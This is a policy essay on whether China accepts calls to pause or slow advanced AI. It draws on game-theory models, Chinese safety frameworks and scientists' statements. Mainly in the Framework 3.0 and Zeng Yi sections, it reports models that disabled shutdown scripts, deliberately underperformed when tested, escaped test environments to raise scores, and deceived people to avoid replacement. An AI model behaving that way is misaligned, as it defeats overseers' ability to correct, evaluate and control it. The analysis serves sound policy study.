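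The maxim also equates a slower pace with a halt. In the RAND model, the cautious choice is a baseline pace with more attention to risk, and one of the two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence anyway. Zeng Yi argued for the six-month pause of 2023, but a country that followed his advice would also still be developing AI. He told the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao that society had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that each advance in the technology needs an advance in ethics and safety (Shen, 2023).

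Even a follower that slowed down alone might lose less ground than the maxim suggests. In Gan's main scenario, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so halving its own research while still absorbing those ideas would slow its initial progress by only about a tenth. Gan inferred that share from assumed lags rather than measuring it, and a laboratory that does less research may also get worse at using other people's. A slowdown could still be a bad idea for China, depending on how much progress it would lose.

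### What a defender of the maxim can reply

A defender of the maxim can argue that if one side cheats on a pause undetected, the honest side is restraining itself alone, and the maxim applies to it. Su and Jia point out that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large installations, which inspectors can watch, whereas AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily. Supporters of a pause answer that training the most advanced models still takes large data centres. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, would have inspectors count chips and audit training sites.

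Inspection might work at first and fail later. Both sides keep acquiring chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a side that cheats needs to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, this time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, and voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, but doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

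Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the secrets a country reveals by admitting inspectors. The 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated would still go undetected about 68 percent of the time. A government that regards falling behind as the greatest danger might find that risk unacceptable.

Another reply is that a pause freezes the leader's advantage, a complaint that Chinese critics also made about the American appeals of late 2026. The example assumed that the two states start level. If one starts behind, it gets −5 from a mutual slowdown (−4 for its position and −1 for the risk of an accident). If both continue, it gets −10 if it stays behind, −6 if it draws level and −2 if it pulls ahead. Assuming it must end up either ahead or behind, it needs a better than 62 percent chance of overtaking for continuing to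 be the better choice. On these numbers, a state that is behind has reason to refuse a pause only if it is fairly confident of winning.

A trailing state has more reason to hesitate over a pause than a leading one. Suppose one state in the winner-takes-all race of Roussel and colleagues has a lead that makes it 73 percent likely to win. By their formulas, the leader joins a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.4 times the value of a safe win, but the follower joins only at about 2.8 times. Su and Jia fear that AI controls modelled on nuclear ones would remind latecomers of the limits the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed on them, and prompt them to rush ahead before the rules become fixed.

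A pause could still let the follower catch up, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms rather than two states. In one pattern of play, the follower races while the leader pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. A treaty could likewise let China reach the frontier before both countries stop. But according to Gan, countries closer in capability have less time to respond to a breakout. This would make the terms fairest to the follower the hardest to enforce.

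The last reply is that development produces safety. Su and Jia argue that AI is an infrastructure technology as well as a weapons technology, and that developing it brings stabilizing factors that can offset the visible risks. A stronger model might also help researchers find flaws in other models. Gan's equations can account for this, but in his main calculation he assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. If safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, an early pause gains less than he estimates.

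The maxim affects when to pause AI more than whether to pause it. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, but they would keep developing AI until 2035, when it matches top human experts. They would then pause for five years while safety research continued.

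## What may be said in China about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials can say in print that AI might escape human control, and even that it might threaten human survival. In 2026 the premier, the president and the committee that writes the country's AI safety framework all also brought up how fast AI is advancing. They proposed tests, standards, human override, emergency plans and international rules as remedies. No request for slower development has been found in these statements. The closest proposal comes from experts, who want a power to suspend particular dangerous projects.

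### How loss of control entered official texts

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 has one clause on the subject, which asks developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The Initiative doesn't describe how people might lose that control. The surrounding text calls for more explainable systems, testing graded by risk, and technology that others can audit and trace. China also supports discussing an international AI body within the United Nations framework. The phrase "step by step" (循序渐进) in the text refers to how countries should reach agreement on governance, not to slowing AI development.

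The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, included a scenario in which humans lose control of AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls it China's first explicit scenario of this kind. The drafters thought they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and eventually competing with humans for control.

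A year later, Version 2.0 put a sudden leap in intelligence at the start of that sequence. It also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory explained the change in a commentary on the internet regulator's website. According to China Daily, he called it a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and said the framework protects humanity's long-term survival, among other things.

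The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was released by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, on 14 September 2026. A boxed passage cites industry reports of dangerous behaviour that had already happened. In these reports, some models disabled a shutdown script and carried on working after a user told them to stop. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The passage names no company, but this last case sounds very like what OpenAI's agents did to the model repository Hugging Face that July.

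The preface to version 3.0 goes further. It describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. An official committee has thus named the pace of AI as a concern, but on the next page it makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), as it did in 2024.

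Li Qiang and Xi Jinping had already spoken that summer about both the speed of new technology and the need to control it. In Dalian, Li called the speed of technological progress "unprecedented" and warned of serious consequences if governance "fails to keep pace", The Standard reported. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and that measures to "forestall loss of control" needed constant refinement, according to the translation in the July edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would have welcomed a call to slow down, but it presents the passage only as a warning that AI could escape human control.

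Both leaders took the speed of AI as given and wanted government to catch up with it. Framework 3.0 describes this as governance that "runs alongside" the technology (随行伴跑), which means regulators have to match developers' speed, whatever it is.

### The remedies

To address loss of control, Framework 2.0 proposed that humans keep control at critical stages of an AI system and make the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that, under the framework, operators could use "circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system that is already running but doesn't prevent a laboratory from training a stronger one.

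The May 2026 policy on AI agents, issued by the internet regulator, the state economic planner and the industry ministry, works in the same way. It lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users keep the final say over agents' decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters report, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

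Framework 3.0 sets out five principles, none of which includes slowing AI development. The one on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost the same list Xi gave in July. Another recommends regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can try new products and make mistakes without the usual penalties. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, who works at a research institute that helped write the framework, described a testing process in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

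Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, raised a different problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports that he warned of unrestrained competition in AI. Of all the leaders' remarks, a supporter of a reciprocal slowdown could most easily build on this one, because two countries can hardly restrain a race without affecting its speed. But "unrestrained" may only mean "without common rules". Chinese officials also have another complaint about how rivals compete. Framework 3.0 lists export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI *anquan* risk in their own right, as well as models that refuse to shut down.

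| Date | Text or speaker | Risk named | Remedy | Is pace mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI leaving human control (implied) | Explainability, graded testing, a possible body under the UN | As background, not as a danger |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, Davos | Unrestrained competition | Some restraint on competition (implied) | Indirectly |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A leap in intelligence, then self-copying and power-seeking | Human final decision, circuit breakers | As a danger |
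| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" | Detecting, blocking and recovering; users decide | None reported |
| June 2026 | Li Qiang, Dalian | Losing control of technology | Governance that keeps pace | As a danger |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, Shanghai | Loss of control | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response, a global framework | As a danger |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models resisting shutdown; self-improvement outrunning control | As in Xi's speech, plus testing and sandboxes | As a danger |

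The last column shows a change in how the speed of AI development is treated. The 2023 text notes in its opening lines that AI is developing rapidly but doesn't present this as a danger, whereas Li, Xi and Framework 3.0 all treat it as part of the problem. None of the remedies in the table addresses speed, unless Ding's remark counts.

Most of these texts are also not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on the state broadcaster's programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, though regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the internet regulator has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and maintains its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

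But guidance can quickly become firmer. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer add that companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped with version 2.0, so the framework also reflects what developers are willing to accept. They judge that China, in both words and actions, gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks.

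The framework is least developed on catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) credits TC260 with calling for consensus guidelines on them. A year later, version 3.0 still proposed studying such guidelines. The committee's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies classifies and grades incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it doesn't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

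### Proposals to stop something

Some Chinese statements do mention stopping. One, quoted in the April edition of MIRI's collection, calls for testing throughout an AI system's life so that humanity has "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The button would stop a system that had gone wrong, so someone could support it and still want the next system as soon as possible.

Two proposals, both described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, go further because they also cover research and development. The first came in November 2025 from an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organizes. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, which had about 40 contributors. They proposed international emergency protocols that countries would activate when they identified a catastrophic risk. Possible steps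 include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models.

The second proposal is a law. Zhou Hui, a jurist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He calls this power a legal "safety valve" and would set strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. Zhou also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He comes closer to criticizing the maxim than anyone in the table, although he expects his law to promote development too.

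These are exceptions to the pattern of tests and standards, but neither is a slowdown. Work would continue at full speed until a trigger was met, and then only the dangerous part would stop. Of the five demands set out earlier, both fall under limits on particular dangerous systems, the kind of limit that Gao Wen accepted while opposing a general slowdown. How much work stopped would depend heavily on the trigger. If it covered any system capable of improving itself, a suspension could halt much of the work at the frontier.

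Neither proposal is government policy. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out its safety altogether, so Concordia AI concludes that experts, more than political leaders, drive the discussion of extreme risks there. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at present. Still, both texts appeared openly, one of them at the regulator's own conference, which means that an expert in good standing can propose stopping some AI development. (The individual scientists who ask for more than this come up in the next part.)

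### What research institutes publish

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gives the clearest official reason for not treating loss of control as urgent. In a November 2025 report, summarized by Concordia AI, it ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the underlying technology. Loss of control over human-level AI scores very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. CAICT therefore rates it a "medium-low" priority, below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

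This reasoning doesn't depend on the maxim. A government that thinks a disaster is distant has little reason to slow down for it now, whatever it believes about falling behind. But the reasoning holds only if the estimate of likelihood is right, and that estimate is out of date. Ten months later, TC260 was describing models that disabled their own shutdown scripts.

CAICT was much more worried about what people could already do with AI. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two high risk and nine medium. Non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm unmodified. A state institute can evidently publish unflattering results about leading Chinese companies. According to the report, foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while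 Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT frames even safety in terms of development. In the preface to its January 2026 report, the institute describes a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮), in which innovation leads to applications and applications lead to more innovation. It argues that industry can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" (安全内核) is built into the wheel. The image makes safety part of continued development and includes nothing that would slow it down.

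Concordia AI, which is not a state body, publishes more about loss of control. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried the group's risk monitoring for the first quarter. The main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The group's annual review, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, appeared on 14 July. In August, the group reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

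Concordia AI launched the new version of its monitoring platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and People's Daily had covered the previous version. This is a lot of freedom for a private group whose measurements don't make the industry look good. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

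University researchers also write about the subject. For a forum at the same conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on how risks change in "the age of superintelligence" and how ethics should respond. Chinese academics can therefore name superintelligence in a title and treat it as a serious subject.

### The security minister's fears

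Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also fears losing control, but mainly to people rather than to AI. In an April article in the Party journal Qiushi (Chen 2026), he says that hostile foreign forces aim their subversion directly at the leadership of the Communist Party and at the socialist system. In the next passage, he describes AI as a contest between great powers that has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat", citing its use to identify targets and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran.

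Chen wrote again on 13 September, warning that the American models Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI *anquan* across the board, Reuters reported. The piece is probably the China Cyberspace article mentioned earlier, in which he asked for more Party control over AI.

Both articles describe someone hostile using AI. TC260 worries instead about a model that resists its own developers, and Chen's remedies would do little about that. More Party control could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not make the model obey the Party. The two fears may still converge because, as Sheehan and Singer remark, an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. That gives a security minister his own reason to take the engineers seriously.

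Chen has not concluded that China should go slower. Although he is a minister responsible for security, he asked the country in Qiushi to advance development "without pause" (不停步) and to maintain security without relaxing. He was writing about national development in general, so this was not a ruling on AI. His wording closely follows the leadership's formula of pursuing both goals, and it leaves no room for stopping work on either.

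## Who in China has called for slowing or prohibiting advanced AI?

The clearest Chinese call to go slower on AI appeared in Chinese in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. On 9 January 2026, the paper printed a dialogue between Zeng Yi and its commentator Peng Fei on page 7. Zeng ended by saying it would be better to slow down slightly (宁可稍稍放慢节奏) and lay solid foundations for safety than to chase quick results and lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from.

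Five weeks later, China Daily ran its English excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry," which summarized the idea in his last sentence. He had already made that point to Chinese readers.

### The January interview in two languages

The editors of the English version also cut Peng's questions and changed some of what Zeng said. The table compares their excerpts with the full Chinese interview, which Global Times republished on its Chinese website.

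| Subject | People's Daily, 9 January | China Daily, 13 February |
|---|---|---|
| The statement of October 2025 | A call to "put off" (暂缓) developing superintelligence | A call for a temporary "prohibition" |
| Behaviour of current models | They deceive people to avoid replacement and hide misconduct during tests | Omitted |
| Core risk | Failed alignment and loss of control | Omitted, though superintelligence would be "less controllable" |
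| Who is racing | Some developed countries, with "the accelerator to the floor" (油门踩到底), in Peng's words | Omitted |
| Who must prevent reckless development | All sovereign states, especially developed countries with advanced technology | "Those countries with advanced AI technologies" |
| Pace | Better to slow down slightly | Better "to slow down a bit" |

Chinese readers got a more alarming account of the danger than readers of the excerpts in China Daily. Zeng told them that the greatest risks were loss of control and failed alignment, meaning a system whose goals do not match human values. He also cited research on existing models as a sign of what might follow. China Daily's cuts are the opposite of what one would expect if editors allowed frightening talk about AI only for foreigners, but its editors may have made them to save space.

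Dropping the word "developed" changes who ought to slow down. The English wording plainly includes China. Zeng's Chinese sentence also includes China, because it begins with all sovereign states, but Chinese diplomats class China as a developing country. A reader of People's Daily could therefore conclude that the duty falls mainly on the United States and its allies, particularly as Peng had just accused some developed countries of racing.

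In both versions, Zeng was talking about superintelligence. He said that artificial general intelligence, which he described as a tool at or near the human level, had very broad prospects. He called safety the "first principle" of developing superintelligence, which assumes that somebody will develop it. He objected to developing it blindly without rules, and he wanted an efficient international body able to act. This amounts to a shared slowdown on the way to superintelligence rather than a prohibition.

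Peng opened by asking why so many scientists and public figures had signed the October 2025 statement. Zeng explained what worried them but didn't endorse their demand. Neither man named any Chinese signatory or said whether Zeng had signed.

Just before his advice on pace, Zeng praised China for stressing "coordinating development and security" and for its Global AI Governance Initiative, so he presented a slower pace as something the leadership's own formula allows. He didn't mention the maxim "not developing is the greatest insecurity", which would have been much harder to use in this way.

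Zeng's recommendation of a slower pace was a single sentence at the end of an interview, not a campaign, and its publication in the Party's own newspaper did not make it policy. But its appearance there is strong evidence against a blanket ban on such recommendations. It is unclear whether Zeng could have said the same about the models that Chinese companies were then training, or asked China to slow down first.

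### The pause that Zeng called necessary

Zeng had gone further in 2023, when he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In May of that year, Shen interviewed him for Wen Hui Bao about why he had signed. Zeng answered that generative AI was developing so quickly that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said that companies were all releasing large models, but few people were talking about how to prevent harm.

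He therefore considered a six-month pause "necessary" (必要的), so that developers could deal with some of the risks and think properly about the others. He thought six months was worth trying but doubted that it would be long enough. He saw AI as a threat as important as climate change, and perhaps more urgent.

Among the statements examined here, this is the strongest demand by a named scientist in mainland China to appear in a mainland newspaper. Zeng wanted a halt to the next generation of models, which companies were preparing to train. In January 2026 he asked only for a slightly slower approach to superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. The change may be partly due to the questions, since Shen asked him about the pause letter and Peng about superintelligence.

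The 2023 pause would also have affected American companies first. Few laboratories elsewhere were close to GPT-4 that spring, so a Chinese company could have kept improving its models for some time before reaching the limit. Zeng did not make this argument.

Shen's companion article, on the same page of Wen Hui Bao, quoted the opposite view from Liang Zheng, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, who was fairly optimistic. Liang compared AI with cars, which had brakes before they went on mass sale and got airbags a century later. He conceded that AI was moving unusually fast, but thought China's draft rules of April 2023 had already put a "halter" (笼头) on generative AI by requiring reliable training data, notices on generated content and liability for harm. He favoured strict limits on its use only in high-risk fields.

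Shen also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the idea of stopping it was too naive. Readers in Shanghai could therefore compare arguments for and against a pause from people who all took the danger seriously.

Three weeks later, Zeng described the same letter much more gently in an English essay, "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". Global Times published it on 4 June 2023, and ai-ethics-and-governance.institute also carries the text. The essay covers both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence appeal that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng had signed both. As noted earlier, he denies in this essay any aim of impeding development, and he uses the word "pause" only when giving the letter's title.

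Instead of a pause, he asked developers to publish solutions to safety problems and put their systems through extreme tests. He also wanted a Global AI Safety Committee that included every country. He admitted that perhaps only a minority had signed so far, but predicted that most people would join once a minority had stepped forward.

The interview and the essay don't strictly contradict each other, since Zeng may have believed that six months without new giant models would help AI develop more steadily afterwards. But a reader of the essay would not learn that he considered the pause necessary. He was blunter in Chinese and more reassuring in English, the opposite of what one would expect if he called for restraint only when addressing foreigners. In People's Daily, he also recommended slowing down, so one can predict little about what he will ask for from the language he is using.

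In the June essay, Zeng also argued that existing AI, which he considered a mere information-processing tool, could threaten human survival without any superintelligence. Such a system doesn't understand life or death, so it could do something fatal without recognizing it, and people might not notice in time. People could also misuse it. He called these dangers more pressing than superintelligence. If he was right, his later position of slowing down only on the way to superintelligence would not address the more urgent dangers. In 2026 he proposed handling short-term problems such as disinformation and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating models, which does not require anyone to slow down.

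### Warnings of extinction without a request to slow down

Most of Zeng's other public statements warn of severe risk but don't address how fast AI should be developed. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He added that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do so. Both remarks are in MIRI's July 2026 collection.

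Zeng repeated the warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. The headline on the news site Guancha (2026), *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, included his claim that the risk of extinction has always existed, and the large web portal Sina carried the report. Zeng told the forum that nobody would ever build a mathematically safe AI. He argued that people should therefore never let AI make decisions for them, and that it would be a social disaster if they lost control of their own conduct, beginning with AI agents.

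According to Guancha's short report, Zeng drew a conclusion about how people should use AI from his view that no AI can be completely safe. Someone else with that view might conclude that people shouldn't build the most powerful kinds. If superintelligence had to be proved safe first, his view would make a temporary prohibition permanent. In November, at Wuzhen, Zeng was more reassuring about how safe a model could become.

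Zeng's views in July and November are compatible, because a highly safe model can still fall short of mathematical certainty. But they make the January advice look like an exception. Although Zeng has warned about extinction for years, he has only occasionally asked for a slower pace, and his requests have become milder since 2023.

His positions have not visibly damaged his standing. When he wrote the June 2023 essay, he belonged to the national committee on the governance of new-generation AI. By July 2026 he held a named chair at Renmin University in Beijing and headed an institute for AI safety and governance. Few people had comparable credentials when they were asked to sign the same letters, so his case does not show that others could sign without consequences.

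### The scientists around Zeng

Zeng leads the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) with other scholars who fear catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry in the late 2010s. After dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the association's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks.

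In the remarks that MIRI quotes, neither Yao nor Xue asks anyone to develop AI more slowly, though in principle their group is the most likely to do so. Yao warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". Xue complained at the panel with Sanders that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

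Their association is not set up to call for a slowdown or ban either. It was launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had led China's leaders to promote AI even more urgently. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It showed few signs of testing Chinese models the way the British and American safety institutes tested models in their countries, and it imposed no binding requirements on developers.

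One member of the association, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent development and balance the safety experts. The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

The most specific limits that these scientists have accepted came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. In March 2024, participants at the Beijing meeting agreed on five red lines. Yao signed the statement, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They said that no AI system should:

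- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The five red lines limit particular dangerous systems. A laboratory could obey them all and still train stronger models as fast as it liked, provided it could show that the models stayed within the limits. In practice, the limits might slow it down considerably, because it is hard to show that a model isn't hiding an ability, and a strict reading of the first red line would require human approval whenever AI systems build their successors.

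Zhang's signature is useful evidence because the academy he chaired both develops AI models and studies their risks. Signing shows that he and the others support these limits, but not that they want a general slowdown.

### How much support does MIRI's collection show?

MIRI compiled the best-known list of encouraging Chinese statements, and its July 2026 edition has twelve entries. Only one, Zeng's signature on the 2023 letter, records a request for a pause. Because MIRI campaigns for a halt, readers might still take the list as evidence that many influential Chinese people want one too.

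Two Chinese officials have supported narrower limits on AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He also asked that humanity keep the ability to press a stop button, and wanted to ensure that machines do not kill autonomously.

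It is less clear whether Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was calling for a slowdown in his speech at Davos. In MIRI's version, he warned that continued "reckless competition" among countries would result in a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. He proposed that countries and international organizations discuss robust rules under the United Nations, but he didn't say the rules should slow anyone down.

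The remaining entries contain warnings or requests for cooperation. Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework "as soon as possible". China and the United States both agreed in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that international cooperation is the best way to address many AI risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in April 2025 that the two countries should build trust to deal with existential risks.

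MIRI presents these quotations as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, and they support that claim. Countries would have to coordinate to agree on a reciprocal pause, but also to set testing standards or run an emergency hotline, neither of which requires a pause. The entries that name a remedy mostly concern rules, monitoring, early warning and UN discussions. A negotiator could use them to start a conversation about slowing down, but would be wrong to claim that China had already agreed to the idea.

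### A foreign critic of the race in Shanghai

Chinese conference organizers also give a platform to foreigners who dislike the AI race. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Jin (2025) interviewed him there for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*. Russell hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to be first to build superintelligent machines, so that developers could focus on keeping control of their systems.

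Jin wrote without disapproval that Russell had signed the 2023 pause letter, and explained what the letter asked for. Jin also listed Hinton as a signatory, but Shen had reported at the time that Hinton, then still at Google, stayed silent about it. So two years after the letter, an outlet in China could describe the demand for a pause and present one of its supporters as an authority.

Russell's quoted remarks are milder than the letter. He criticized a mentality without naming a country, and said that AI has value only if people can trust it. A Chinese official could agree with all of this. Because Russell is a visitor and the interview was in English, it is better evidence of what Yicai will print than of what Chinese scientists want.

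### The Chinese statements sorted by demand

The next table lists the main statements by people in China in date order, with the demand each comes closest to. It includes two proposals described earlier, from the World Internet Conference's experts and the jurist Zhou Hui, because both would allow a halt to some research. Zhou's proposal comes last because its date is unclear.

| Date | Speaker or signatories | What they asked for | Closest demand |
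|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Zeng Yi, in Wen Hui Bao | A halt of at least six months above the level of GPT-4 | Reciprocal pause, meant to be verifiable but with no method set out |
| June 2023 | Zeng Yi, in Global Times | Testing and a global safety committee | None |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, at the UN | A stop button and no autonomous killing | Limits on particular systems |
| March 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and others | Five red lines | Limits on particular systems |
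| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, at Davos | An end to reckless competition, through UN rules | Unclear |
| June 2025 | Andrew Yao | Attention to existential risks | None |
| November 2025 | Zeng Yi and other experts, World Internet Conference | Power to suspend risky experiments in an emergency | Limits on particular systems |
| January 2026 | Zeng Yi, in People's Daily | A slightly slower pace towards superintelligence | General slowdown, but only for superintelligence |
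| July 2026 | Zeng Yi, at the World Peace Forum | Human control and human decisions | None |
| December 2026 | Gao Wen | Restrictions on systems that can change their own goals | Limits on particular systems |
| Undated | Zhou Hui | Legal power to suspend specific high-risk technologies | Limits on particular systems |

The most common demand is for limits on particular dangerous systems. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop support such limits, including Gao, who opposes a general slowdown, according to 72news.ru. Zeng made the only two requests in the table that come close to slowing AI as a whole, speaking to Wen Hui Bao and People's Daily.

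The table has no row for a prohibition on superintelligence. A Chinese scientist who signed the October 2025 statement would belong in such a row, even if they had said nothing about it in China. No one listed asks for a full reciprocal pause, in which each side stops only if it can check that the other has stopped. The 2023 letter comes closest, because it called for all laboratories to stop at once and for the pause to be verifiable, but it didn't explain how to verify it.

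No one listed here openly asks China to pause alone. Zeng, who comes closest to wanting a pause, has always addressed laboratories or countries in general. The only group he singled out in People's Daily was the developed countries.

The table contains mostly officials and eminent scientists, so it can't rule out such a call from someone else. A student on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, or an anonymous Weibo user could have demanded that Beijing stop first, and the demand wouldn't appear in professors' interviews or official speeches. Such a demand might be poorly received. In a September 2026 column for the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *AI"养虎为患"论的"虎"是谁？*, 黄伟曼 (2026) noted that some commentators in China were describing the dispute over AI's speed as part of an "AI new cold war". People who see AI in those terms would probably regard a unilateral pause as surrender.

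## How did China answer the American calls to slow down in late 2026?

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked their industry to slow down, and Chinese officials, executives and scientists had to respond in public. None of them is known to have agreed. They gave several different reasons, and hardly any of them cited the maxim that "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The first appeal also came with a demand to limit China's access to chips, so they could reject it without rejecting a slowdown.

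### The essay of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay asking AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him that weekend. Amodei thought AI's abilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. One of his reasons was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

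Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and urged the United States to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that he did not want China to speed up while America slowed down. He also wanted to stop Chinese developers from "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His company, Anthropic, had argued for staying ahead four months earlier in *2028* (2026), which calls an American and allied lead "essential" and names chips as the most important ingredient of AI.

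The two halves of the essay fit together from an American point of view, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken. But the restrictions make a slowdown less attractive to China, which would be slowing down from behind and would have fewer chips to catch up with if the agreement collapsed. The chip controls would also hold China back whether or not it agreed to slow down.

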